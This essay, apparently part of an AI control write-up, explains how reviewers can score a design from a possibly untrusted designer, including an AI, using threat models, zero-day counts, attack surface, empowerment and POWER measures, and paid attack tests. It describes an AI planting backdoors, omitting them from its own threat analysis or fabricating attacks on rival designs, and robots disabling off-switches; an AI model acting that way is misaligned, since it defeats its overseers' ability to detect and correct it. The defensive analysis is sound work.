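Suppose a designer offers a company two programs for recording invoices, and both pass every test. In design A, suppliers upload invoices to a public server, where the designer's parser (the code that extracts data from a file) reads them. In design B, employees log in through the company's existing system and enter the invoices on a server inside the company's network. The company's firewall stops B's server from connecting to anything outside that network.

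The attacker wants to copy all the invoices. The costs are invented and are in thousands of dollars. To attack design A, an outsider can find a flaw in the parser for 50 and pose as a supplier to reach the service for 10. To attack design B, the outsider can steal an employee's credential for 30 and reach the internal network for 15. With either design, the outsider could instead bribe an administrator for 100.

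- Design A: min(50 + 10, 100) = 60
- Design B: min(30 + 15, 100) = 45

Against outsiders, A is the better choice, because the cheapest attack on it costs a third more.

### Redrawing the diagram

If the designer may be the attacker, the analyst cannot rely on the designer's account of the system. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) argues that vendors should publish their threat models because outsiders otherwise need a lot of work and expertise to reconstruct them from the code. That is good advice for honest vendors, but an untrusted designer could leave a data flow out of the threat model's diagram, and the analyst would then never consider the threats to it.

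As with the attack surface, someone other than the designer should therefore draw a new diagram from the code, the configuration and the permissions. It should include every flow that the permissions allow, and the designer should have to explain any flow missing from the original diagram. AI can do some of this work. For example, *ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that generates attack trees from a project's source code.

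A threat model's assumptions need the same check too. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) reports that analysts usually leave them implicit. When Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE on students, one team assumed that a data store had unlimited capacity. The rules allowed this, and it left the team with fewer threats to consider. A malicious designer who supplies the assumptions could choose ones that rule out their own attack.

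### Recalculating the costs for the designer

The analyst should also assume that the designer knows every hidden behavior in their own code. Exploiting the parser flaw in design A costs an outsider 50, because finding it takes a long search. For a designer who planted the flaw, the cost is only 2, to prepare the file that triggers it. Reaching the company's internal network costs the designer 10 instead of 15, because they learned its layout while preparing B for installation. Stealing a credential still costs 30, because the designer did not write the login system and has no account.

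| Design | Step | Cost to an outsider | Cost to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Find a parser flaw | 50 | 2 |
| A | Reach the service | 10 | 10 |
| A | Both steps | 60 | 12 |
| B | Steal a credential | 30 | 30 |
| B | Reach the internal network | 15 | 10 |
| B | Both steps | 45 | 40 |

B is now the better choice. A reviewer worried about both attackers can compare the designs by their lower totals, 12 for A and 40 for B, and would also choose B.

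The figure of 2 is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it. A would be safer than B against the designer only if exploiting the parser flaw cost the designer more than 30. The result depends much more on who wrote the login system. If the designer wrote it, exploiting a planted flaw there might also cost 2, and B's total would fall to 12, the same as A's. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) counts it as a failure when analysts report probabilities without checking how much they depend on the least certain inputs, and cost estimates need the same check.

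If the designer is honest, nobody planted a flaw and the figure of 2 is far too low. But a reviewer who can't tell whether the designer is honest has to plan for the worst case. In that case, the designer's own code does almost nothing to make an attack harder, and nearly all the protection comes from parts of the system that the designer does not control.

In 2007 Atzeni and Lioy proposed scoring a network separately for each place an attacker might start, to show where an attacker would be most dangerous. Their method assumes an outsider with no privileges, but a reviewer could apply it starting from the accounts and connections the designer has.

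The designer's attack costs can change after deployment. Suppose B develops a fault after six months, and the company gives the designer an account to fix it. The designer no longer has to steal a credential, so an attack on B costs min(30, 0) + 10 = 10. This is less than A's 12, so the ranking reverses again. A designer could plan for this by planting a fault that nobody else can easily fix.

The attack tree should include steps that become possible only later, such as support access, software updates and connections to new systems. The company can remove the support branch by having someone else maintain the program.

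### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

It is hard to estimate what an unknown flaw would cost to find. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2014), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, count the unknown flaws that an attack requires instead. They start from an attack graph, which links each possible step of an attack to the conditions it requires and the access it provides. For an asset *a*, such as full control of a certain computer, the score is:

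*k*(*a*) = the minimum, over all attack sequences that reach *a*, of the number of different unknown flaws used

If two steps use the same flaw, it counts once. An attack tree that simply adds up costs would charge for it twice.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wants full control of computer 2. Outsiders can reach computer 1, which runs a web server and a remote login service, but a firewall blocks them from computer 2, which runs the same login service. Policy 1 lets anyone connect to the login service on computer 1, while policy 2 allows only certain addresses. None of the software has a known flaw, so a vulnerability scanner would rate the network as secure under either policy.

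| Route to computer 2 | Unknown flaws needed, policy 1 | Unknown flaws needed, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Through the web server on computer 1, then the login service on computer 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Through the login services on both computers | 1 | 2 |
| Through the firewall, then the login service on computer 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Minimum (*k*) | 1 | 2 |

Policy 1 is weaker because one flaw in the login service gives an attacker access to both computers. Under policy 2, the attacker also needs a flaw in the address filter.

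Even small networks can give surprising results. In one, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to take over a server. After the server gets a backup, taking over both machines requires one, two or three flaws, depending on where the backup is. In another, running different web server software on three machines doesn't change the number of flaws needed, because the shortest attack uses only one of those machines.

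Wang and colleagues also mention an older metric that averages the lengths of all attack paths. An untrusted designer could raise that average by adding long, pointless paths, without making the shortest path any longer.

The case for counting flaws is that an attacker is unlikely to have several unknown ones at once, though the Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial control systems, used four. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring a higher *k* when more unknown flaws are available, which is a reason to raise it now that AI models find and exploit flaws cheaply.

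An untrusted designer could have planted all the necessary flaws, so a reviewer should count only the flaws in components the designer did not write. If the designer wrote the login service in the example, *k* falls to 0 under policy 1 and to 1 under policy 2. If the designer also wrote the web server, *k* is 0 under both. Wang and colleagues warn that if the analyst assumes every computer has a malicious insider, every network gets the worst score and the measure is useless for comparing them.

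Calculating *k* exactly is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network. Checking whether an attacker needs more than some small fixed number of flaws is much easier, and is often enough. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out that the method assumes a complete attack graph. This is a more serious problem, because if the designer has hidden a connection, the graph will lack the routes that use it.

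### Network attack surface

The count also treats every component as equally likely to have a flaw. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Network Attack Surface*, try to correct this by converting the attack surface of each program on the network into a rough probability that the program contains an exploitable unknown flaw. They multiply these probabilities along a route, because adding up the attack surfaces would make a longer route score as more dangerous even though it requires more steps.

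Courier, one of the mail servers compared earlier, gets 0.384. A route through a firewall, Courier and a firewall management tool gets 0.48 × 0.384 × 0.04 = 0.0074, and the network's worst-case score is the highest such product for any route. These values depend on arbitrary constants, so Zhang and colleagues intend them only for comparisons. If the designer had planted a flaw in Courier, Courier's probability would be 1 and this route's score would rise to 0.0192.

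As a check, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores of 34 programs by the number of days since each program's release. They report a positive correlation between this product and the number of known vulnerabilities for 25 of the programs. They attribute the poor fit of the other nine to factors such as a program's popularity with attackers. This is weak evidence, because leaving out the programs that don't fit makes any correlation look stronger.

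### How many threats people miss

All these calculations assume that the analyst has found the important threats. Scandariato and colleagues tested this assumption with 57 master's students, in teams, over three successive years of a university course. The teams applied STRIDE to a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the third year, the teams added login and access controls to the system before applying STRIDE. Security experts then checked the threats the teams had found and counted the ones the teams had missed.

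| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that the teams found | 36% | 31% |

In the first two years, the average team spent 25 hours, found 21 correct threats and missed 39. The best team found 53 and missed two, while the worst found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students did not consider the method difficult and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

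Professionals might do better, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who reportedly had two hours or less. The percentages may also be too favorable, because the experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in the STRIDE catalog. They would not have counted an overlooked backdoor of an unfamiliar kind.

The analysis was still useful. Before using STRIDE, the third-year teams had assumed that some kind of login check existed, although their instructions told them to specify one. Afterward, their requirements included time limits on sessions and monitoring for password guessing.

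The point at which analysts consider risk can also affect which threats they find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019), an industrial case study, compared a technique in which analysts consider risk from the start with one in which they leave it until the end. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats, while the others found more medium- and low-priority ones. The first technique is probably better for a score based on the cheapest serious attack.

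Missed threats usually make a design look safer than it is, because the cheapest attack may be among them. If the cheapest attack were as easy to find as the average one, a team that finds 36 percent of threats would include it only about one time in three. An untrusted designer would choose an attack that is harder to find than average. The cost from an attack tree is therefore not a bounding score. (Overlooking a joint step has the opposite effect and makes an attack look too cheap.)

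### Tests of language models as analysts

Language models can produce a threat model much faster than a team of students. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 100 designs for Amazon's cloud for which security engineers had also written threat models. It measured how many of the engineers' threats each model identified under three classification systems. GPT-4.1 did best when it received the code, a description of how the components connect and three worked examples.

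| Classification system | Coverage by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| STRIDE, with six kinds of threat | 98.7% |
| OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks | 90.0% |
| MITRE ATT&CK, a detailed catalog of attack techniques | 49.9% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the measure does not penalize a model for naming threats that do not apply. A model could probably score well on STRIDE by naming all six kinds of threat every time. The last figure is more relevant to an attack tree, whose leaves have to be specific techniques.

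Other studies compared models with human experts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models from six AI tools for two systems that use biometric login. The tools did poorly compared with people, especially on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats that were not among the 745, but their results were shallower and less reliable than those of experts.

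Even classifying threats that someone else has found can be difficult for models. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted 5G mobile network threats into the STRIDE categories, and the best accuracy was 72 percent. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports that some models gave explanations that contradicted their answers.

Scores also depend on what counts as finding a threat. *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) compared an AI-generated threat model with a hidden list of 11 threats. The threat model covered five well and six partly. Its coverage was 45 percent if partial matches count for nothing, 73 percent if they count as half, and 100 percent if they count in full. A reviewer given a coverage figure should ask how matches were counted.

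Many of the models in these tests are now old, and current ones probably find more. But Shostack + Friends Blog's *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* examines an AI-written threat model that looks credible and calls it "frankly, a bad threat model". This is one expert's opinion of one answer, but it suggests reviewers should not judge a threat model by how convincing it sounds.

### Checking whether the analysis is good enough

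Shostack's fourth question, whether the analysis was good enough, is the hardest to answer. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, note that threat analysis has no agreed stopping point. *The Danger Within* (2024), which covers insider threats, acknowledges that no evaluation can show that an analyst has found every threat, because some may be unknown to everyone.

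A reviewer can still measure how thorough an analyst is by testing them on systems with known flaws. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* takes this approach with two deliberately vulnerable applications. The researchers' own AI-assisted tool identified more of the vulnerabilities than Microsoft's threat modeling tool did. A reviewer could plant weaknesses in a copy of the design and see how many the analyst finds. The result would apply only to weaknesses like the planted ones, and a capable designer may know of other kinds.

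An AI that produced a design knows the code and can analyze it quickly, but if it planted a weakness, it could leave that branch out of the attack tree, overstate how hard it is to exploit, or bury it in a long list of minor threats. Even an honest AI may miss the same problem as an analyst that it missed as the designer. Munshi and colleagues left Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their test because it had helped create the designs.

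A second AI is a better choice, but it may have the same blind spots if it comes from the same family of models. *ThreatForest* acknowledges this problem, since it used AI models to grade its AI-generated attack trees. Those grades were within one level of the grades from a model in another family 97.6 percent of the time. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but both models could still miss the same threat.

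One of the graders in *ThreatForest* may only lower a score, and it must name a specific defect when it does. A reviewer could apply a similar rule to the designing AI's advice, accepting new attacks and lower estimates of an attack's cost, but never a claim that an attack is impossible or expensive. The AI could then reveal problems but could not hide any that others had found.

This rule is not enough when the reviewer is choosing between designs. In the invoice example, an AI that had planted the flaw in design A could invent an attack on design B with a cost of 8. B would then look worse than A, whose cheapest attack costs the designer 12. The reviewer should therefore accept a reported attack only after someone else has reproduced it. If reproducing it would take too long, the reviewer needs a cost estimate from an analyst who had no part in either design.

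## Measuring how far a design widens the designing AI's options

An attack tree contains only the attacks that someone has thought of. To allow for others, a reviewer can compare what the designing AI could bring about with and without the design in place. If the design greatly increases what the AI could do later, the reviewer has reason to be suspicious, even without knowing how the AI would use its new options. The comparison should include the AI's copies and successors, since they may share its knowledge of the design.

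The score for a design *d* is *O*(*d*) − *O*(*b*), where *O* measures the AI's options and *b* is the baseline. Unlike a list of permissions, this score can include what the AI could gain through a long series of steps. Researchers developed the available measures for other purposes, such as giving robots a general motive or keeping them from breaking things, so a reviewer has to adapt them.

### Empowerment

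Empowerment dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later observes. In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry. Here the actions are the message, and the later state is what arrives:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*), over all *p*(*a*)

- *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, starting now.
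- *S* is the state that the agent observes after the last action.
- *p*(*a*) is the probability with which the agent chooses each sequence.
- *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that *S* reveals about *A*.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that when the outcome of every action is certain, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can reach. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. For example, an agent with two commands, each of which produces the other's result 11 percent of the time, has about half a bit of empowerment instead of one bit.

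Because the formula takes a maximum over all ways of acting, it measures what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and one to another. If the agent acts at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, but the empowerment is 1 bit. A backdoor that responds to one secret command is like the hundredth action, so an estimate based on random inputs would almost miss it.

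### POWER and attainable utility preservation

Empowerment ignores goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure how well an agent could achieve a range of goals on average, and call the result POWER. They represent a goal by a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every state:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

- *s* is the agent's starting state.
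- γ is the discount rate, between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *k* steps later counts γ*ᵏ* times its value.
- *V*\*(*s*, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect from *s* if it pursues *R* as well as possible.
- E is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions.

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. With *k* such states, the POWER is *k*/(*k* + 1).

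Attainable utility preservation measures a change instead of a level. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted to stop robots from doing unintended damage. They give the robot a set of auxiliary goals and penalize any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Here *a* is the action, ∅ is doing nothing, and *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the robot could expect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is divided by the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) to remove the effect of units, and λ times the result is subtracted from the robot's reward for its real task. λ sets how cautious the robot is. A reviewer can treat deploying the design as *a* and keeping the baseline as ∅.

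Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, is similar but counts only lost options:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σ max(reach(*s*′; *x*) − reach(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum is over all *N* possible states *x*, where *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline state. Reach(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent is already in *x*, 0 if it can never get there, and between 0 and 1 if getting there takes time. To measure what the AI gains, a reviewer would swap the two terms.

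### A misleading count

In an invented example, an AI runs a company's reporting system and can publish any one of four reports. It offers the company two new designs, and both pass every test.

- Design A also lets the AI take control of the company's signing key, the secret number that marks a software update as genuine. The AI can reach 4 × 2 = 8 states.
- Design B also lets the AI turn four display settings on or off. It can reach 4 × 2⁴ = 64 states.

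The POWER figures below assume that the AI can reach each state in one step and stay there, and that each state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1.

| System | States the AI can reach | Empowerment | Gain | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 4 | 2 bits | | 0.80 |
| Design A | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.89 |
| Design B | 64 | 6 bits | 4 bits | 0.98 |

Both measures rate B as the more dangerous design, even though B only adds display settings and A could let the AI install software on every customer's machine. This error occurs because the measures treat all states alike.

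*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this error has no upper limit. In its example, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a person who has four possible goals and three turns. With the first interface, the person can flip one of seven switches each turn or leave them alone. This allows 8³ = 512 different histories, or 9 bits, but none of them achieves any of the goals. With the second, the person can achieve any of the four goals, but there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits, since the person reaches one of four goals on one of three turns or never reaches any. A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would therefore choose the first interface.

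A measure by Heitzig and Potham avoids this problem by starting from a list of goals. For each goal *g*, *C*(*g*) is the probability that the agent would achieve it if it tried. The measure is the logarithm of Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ, where the exponent ζ is greater than 1 to favor reliable success. A reviewer could list the outcomes they fear, such as a malicious update, and leave out the logarithm, which is undefined if the sum is zero, as it may be under the baseline. Design A raises the sum from 0 to 1, and design B leaves it at 0. This takes less imagination than an attack tree, which also requires the reviewer to name the routes to each outcome, but it misses any outcome that isn't on the list.

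In less contrived cases, the measures agree more often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 57.8 percent of them, the state with the most empowerment was also the one where the outcome revealed most about the person's goal, compared with 2 percent expected by chance. But every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches to inflate the count.

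### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the company compares both designs with a trusted design for the same task, which also has the four display settings. The trusted design allows 64 states, so B's gain is 0 bits and A's is −3 bits. A now appears to reduce the AI's options, although it is the only design that gives the AI the key.

Subtracting totals causes the error because the loss of display settings offsets the gain of the key. A reviewer can avoid this by counting only the states that the AI could not reach under the trusted design. Design A adds four such states, all of which give the AI control of the key, and design B adds none.

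Research on robots provides some evidence about baselines. Krakovna and colleagues describe three:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the robot began. A robot with this baseline has a reason to prevent changes that would happen anyway. In one simulation, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
- The *inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted. A robot with this baseline may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and put the vase back to break.
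- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its latest action. It avoids both problems.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested several versions of their penalty in five small grid worlds, each with one kind of side effect to avoid.

| Version | What the robot did wrong |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off-switch |
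| Relative reachability | Disabled its off-switch, put the rescued vase back |
| Starting-state baseline | Disabled its off-switch, blocked a moving pallet |
| Inaction baseline | Put the rescued vase back |
| Stepwise baseline, penalty for losses only | Disabled its off-switch |
| Stepwise baseline, penalty for gains and losses | Nothing |

A robot that disables its off-switch gains options, so penalizing only lost options does not discourage it. This is a good reason to count the options an AI gains. But the worlds are tiny, and the researchers built them to expose particular faults, so the results do not show which baseline is best for a real design.

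The stepwise baseline can also lead reviewers to miss gradual growth. Ten updates that each add half a bit will all look minor if reviewers compare each version of a program only with the previous one, but together they multiply the number of reachable states by 32. Reviewers should therefore keep the original baseline as well. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists the choice of baseline among the practical difficulties of impact penalties, along with how to measure the change and how heavily to penalize it.

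### How far ahead to look

Salge and colleagues describe a maze of 100 cells in which an agent can move one cell at a time or stay where it is. With a horizon of five steps, the agent's empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits depending on its position, meaning it can reach between 11 and 46 cells. With a horizon of one step, only the walls next to the agent affect its empowerment. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and can't be used to compare positions.

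A longer horizon reverses the ranking of the company's two designs. Suppose an AI that controls the signing key can send out any one of 1,024 updates in the next step. After two steps, design A allows 4 × 1,026 = 4,104 states, or about 12 bits, because for each of the four reports the AI may have no key, have the key but have sent no update, or have the key and have sent one of the updates. Design B still has only 6 bits. But lengthening the horizon does not fix the count, since a version of B with 20 display settings would have 22 bits, more than A.

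Some options also appear late. The designer in the earlier invoice example received an account only after six months, so a shorter horizon would miss it. POWER has no fixed horizon, but a low γ has a similar effect. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one agent can visit a second state but must return after each visit, while another can move to a second state and stay there. Both have a POWER of about 0.67 when γ is near 0, but when γ is near 1, the first agent's POWER falls to about 0.58 while the second's stays the same. A reviewer who chooses a low γ therefore can't distinguish temporary from permanent access.

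Comparing options immediately after an action can hide most of its effect. In one of the grid worlds, the robot shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch in the first step, the simple formula gives a penalty of only 1, because a robot that waited could still disable the switch in the second step. Yet the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250 at the discount rate of 0.996. Turner and colleagues correct this by simulating several more steps of inaction before comparing the options. A reviewer can likewise compare the AI's options some time after deployment, assuming that it has done nothing in the meantime.

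### Which goals and which states

Choosing a distribution of goals also requires a judgment about what matters. If the goals concern only which report appears and who controls the key, design B's POWER falls from 0.98 to 0.80, while A's stays at 0.89. B's POWER is then the same as the present system's. In the extreme case where the only goal is to be in one particular state, that state has the highest POWER, even if the agent is shut down there.

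Reviewers rarely know an AI's goals, but a rough set may be enough. In the grid worlds, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli take this as a sign that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. The display settings show that random goals can still mislead when a design offers many trivial options.

For empowerment, the equivalent choice is how to group states. If the reviewer treats states that differ only in display settings as the same, B has four states and A has eight, which ranks them sensibly. If the reviewer records only which report appears, A also has four states, and the score no longer reflects the signing key. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats the horizon and the resolution as conventions to set before calculating a value.

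The original definition of empowerment counts only what the agent can observe. In another of Salge and colleagues' examples, an agent can push a box. If it can see the box, its empowerment is higher near the box. If it can't, its empowerment is the same everywhere, even though it can still move the box. Similarly, an AI that could destroy a company's backups but would never find out whether it had succeeded would gain no empowerment from this ability. A reviewer should therefore count states of the owner's system, whether or not the AI can observe them.

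If one design's options include all of the other's, it gives the AI at least as much POWER for every distribution of goals, so these choices don't matter, as with attack surfaces and access policies. In the reporting example, neither design's options include all of the other's.

### Whose options count

An option is useful only to someone who knows about it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent with an enormous number of actions, only two of which lead to special final states. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. One that knows everything except those two actions can choose among three final states and has 3/4, and one that knows all the actions can choose among five and has 5/6. The designer of a backdoor knows the equivalent of those two actions, so an estimate based on what an ordinary user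 could do will understate the designer's POWER.

Copies of an AI can also have options together that none has alone. If a company gives two copies of the same AI one key each for a sensitive action that requires both, scoring the copies separately would show no gain for either. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several that interact. The cautious solution is to treat all the copies as one agent with combined actions, which assumes they cooperate perfectly. A successor that is better at finding attacks may have even more options under the same design.

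A reviewer should also measure the owner's options, since a design can leave the AI's options unchanged while making it impossible for the owner to replace the system. Relative reachability works for this in its original form, which measures lost options, with the owner as the agent.

### Estimates for language-model agents

In the examples so far, someone could list every state. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a method for agents that read and write text, whose states are impossible to list in full. The method converts the text of observations and actions into lists of numbers and trains a neural network to estimate how much each action reveals about later states. In two simple games where the exact values are known, a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those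 values.

The researchers then tested the method in two more realistic environments, WebArena (a set of simulated websites) and τ-bench (a customer service simulation in which agents use software tools).

| Environment | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3, Qwen2.5-32B | Rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and success |
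| WebArena: shopping | The same four | No clear relationship |
| τ-bench: airline | Qwen2.5 in three sizes | Empowerment of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, rising with size and success |
| τ-bench: retail | The same three | Smaller models scored higher but did not perform better |

In the retail test, the small models invented many invalid tool calls, which produced varied error messages that looked like influence over the environment. This is a real example of the display-settings problem. On the Reddit site, Qwen's score was high relative to its poor performance because 40 percent of its attempts left the simulation for real websites. Song and colleagues regard this as irrelevant to the task, which makes sense when measuring ability. But a security reviewer would want to know that an agent had left its test environment, and a high score could prompt them to investigate.

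In the experiment most relevant to a reviewer, Song and colleagues changed the shop administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The average estimate of mutual information was 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The method thus detected a gain in access although nobody had specified that logging in mattered. But the negative figure shows that the estimates contain error, since true mutual information can't be below zero.

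The method has a serious weakness when the AI is not trusted. It measures what Song and colleagues call effective empowerment, which depends on the actions an agent takes, not the best actions it could take, so a backdoor would not raise an AI's score if the AI never used it during the test. The models used are also old, and current ones may have options that these could not find.

None of these studies scored real engineering designs by how much they widen the designer's options, so it is untested whether such a score would identify the more exploitable of two programs. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) is the closest in subject, since it concerns an agent that changes its surroundings to increase its own empowerment.

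### The dispute over power-seeking

POWER is best known for a set of theorems about the incentives of AI systems. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can move toward one of two groups of outcomes, the larger of which contains a copy of the smaller. They take any goal and shuffle which states receive which rewards. Under certain conditions, at least as many of the shuffled goals favor the larger group as favor the smaller one. Since being shut down is usually a single outcome among many, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid it.

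The theorems cover agents that act optimally and see the whole state of their environment. Turner and colleagues caution that real systems rarely do either, and that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. Even within the theory, more POWER is not always better for the agent. In one of their examples, the action that leads to higher POWER (3/4 instead of 2/3) is the best choice for only a third of random goals.

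Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems do not establish a version of this claim strong enough to support the conclusion that power-seeking AI is a major existential risk. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires only bias agents toward certain choices and do not guarantee them.

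*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the claim. It accepts that in many situations no relevant notion of power ranks an agent's options, so the claim does not help predict what the agent will do. But it argues that the claim should be more predictive for AI systems with a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

Most of this dispute does not affect a reviewer, who wants to know what the AI could do and can assume the worst about what it wants. But the point about unranked options does, because if no general notion of power ranks designs A and B, any ranking comes from the reviewer's choice of goals and states. In that case, as with the attack surface, a list of what each design adds is more informative than a single number.

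### Limiting the AI's commands

A reviewer can set an upper limit on empowerment without understanding the design. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give this limit as *T* log₂ *K* bits, where *T* is the number of steps and *K* is the number of actions available at each step. If the AI can send one of eight commands each day, its empowerment is at most 3 bits over one day and 30 bits over ten days. As with privilege, something outside the design has to enforce the restriction on commands, such as a separate machine that passes on only those eight commands and is the AI's only route to the system.

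Low empowerment does not guarantee low exploitability, because limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm they can do. An AI with a single yes-or-no command has at most one bit, but sending "yes" might publish the signing key. A weakness that acts by itself on a fixed date adds nothing to the AI's later options, because it needs no command. The reviewer therefore still needs outside limits on the design's privilege.

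## Measuring exploitability by attacking the design

Hiring attackers, giving them a budget and recording whether they succeed is a more direct way to measure latent exploitability than calculating attack surface, complexity or empowerment. The test produces observed costs instead of the estimates in an attack tree, and it can reveal attacks that nobody thought to include in the tree.

### Setting up an attack test

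The test needs an unambiguous criterion for success. For example, the reviewer can store a random secret in a file that attackers should not be able to read, and count an attempt as a success only if the attacker reports the secret. The reviewer also decides what the attackers start with, such as accounts or source code, and sets a budget for each attempt. These conditions should be the same for every design.

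The price of an attack should include failed attempts. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer pays for 20 attempts on each of two designs, with a limit of $500 per attempt.

| Design | Successes | Cost of each success | Cost of each failure | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $200 | $500 | $8,500 | $1,700 |
| B | 1 | $400 | $500 | $9,900 | $9,900 |

B costs twice as much to attack as A if the reviewer counts only successful attempts, and almost six times as much if the reviewer includes failures. But one success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent, so the reviewer would need many more attempts to measure the difference precisely.

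### Cost to break and bug bounties

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by the cost of breaking into it. Schechter argued that developers neglected security because nobody could measure it in a way customers understood, so a secure product gained no advantage over its competitors. Developers could measure this cost from the start of testing until they retired the product.

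One way to find this cost is to let a market set it. Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005), in *Economics of Software Security*, suggest that vendors offer rewards for vulnerabilities, a practice now known as a bug bounty. A vendor could start with a low reward and raise it until someone reports a flaw. If nobody reports one for $10,000 but someone does for $20,000, the market price of a flaw in that product is probably between the two.

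An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence. Perhaps nobody looked for a flaw, which is likely for a new design that few people have heard of. Someone may also have found one and sold it to a criminal for more than the reward. Since most bounties pay for a report rather than a complete attack, the price may not reflect the work of turning the flaw into an exploit.

Bounties work even less well when the designer is untrusted. A designer who planted a weakness will not report it if using it later is worth more than the reward. If the reward is worth more, the designer could plant extra flaws and have an accomplice report them.

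Later attacks can also cost much less than the first. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, consider thieves who use one vulnerability against many organizations that run the same software. If finding the flaw and writing the exploit costs *F*, and each use costs *e*, then an attack on *N* organizations costs *F*/*N* + *e* per victim. With *F* = $50,000 and *e* = $10, the cost per victim falls from $50,010 for one target to $15 for 10,000 targets. A design that many organizations will use therefore needs to be more expensive to break than one that a single company will use.

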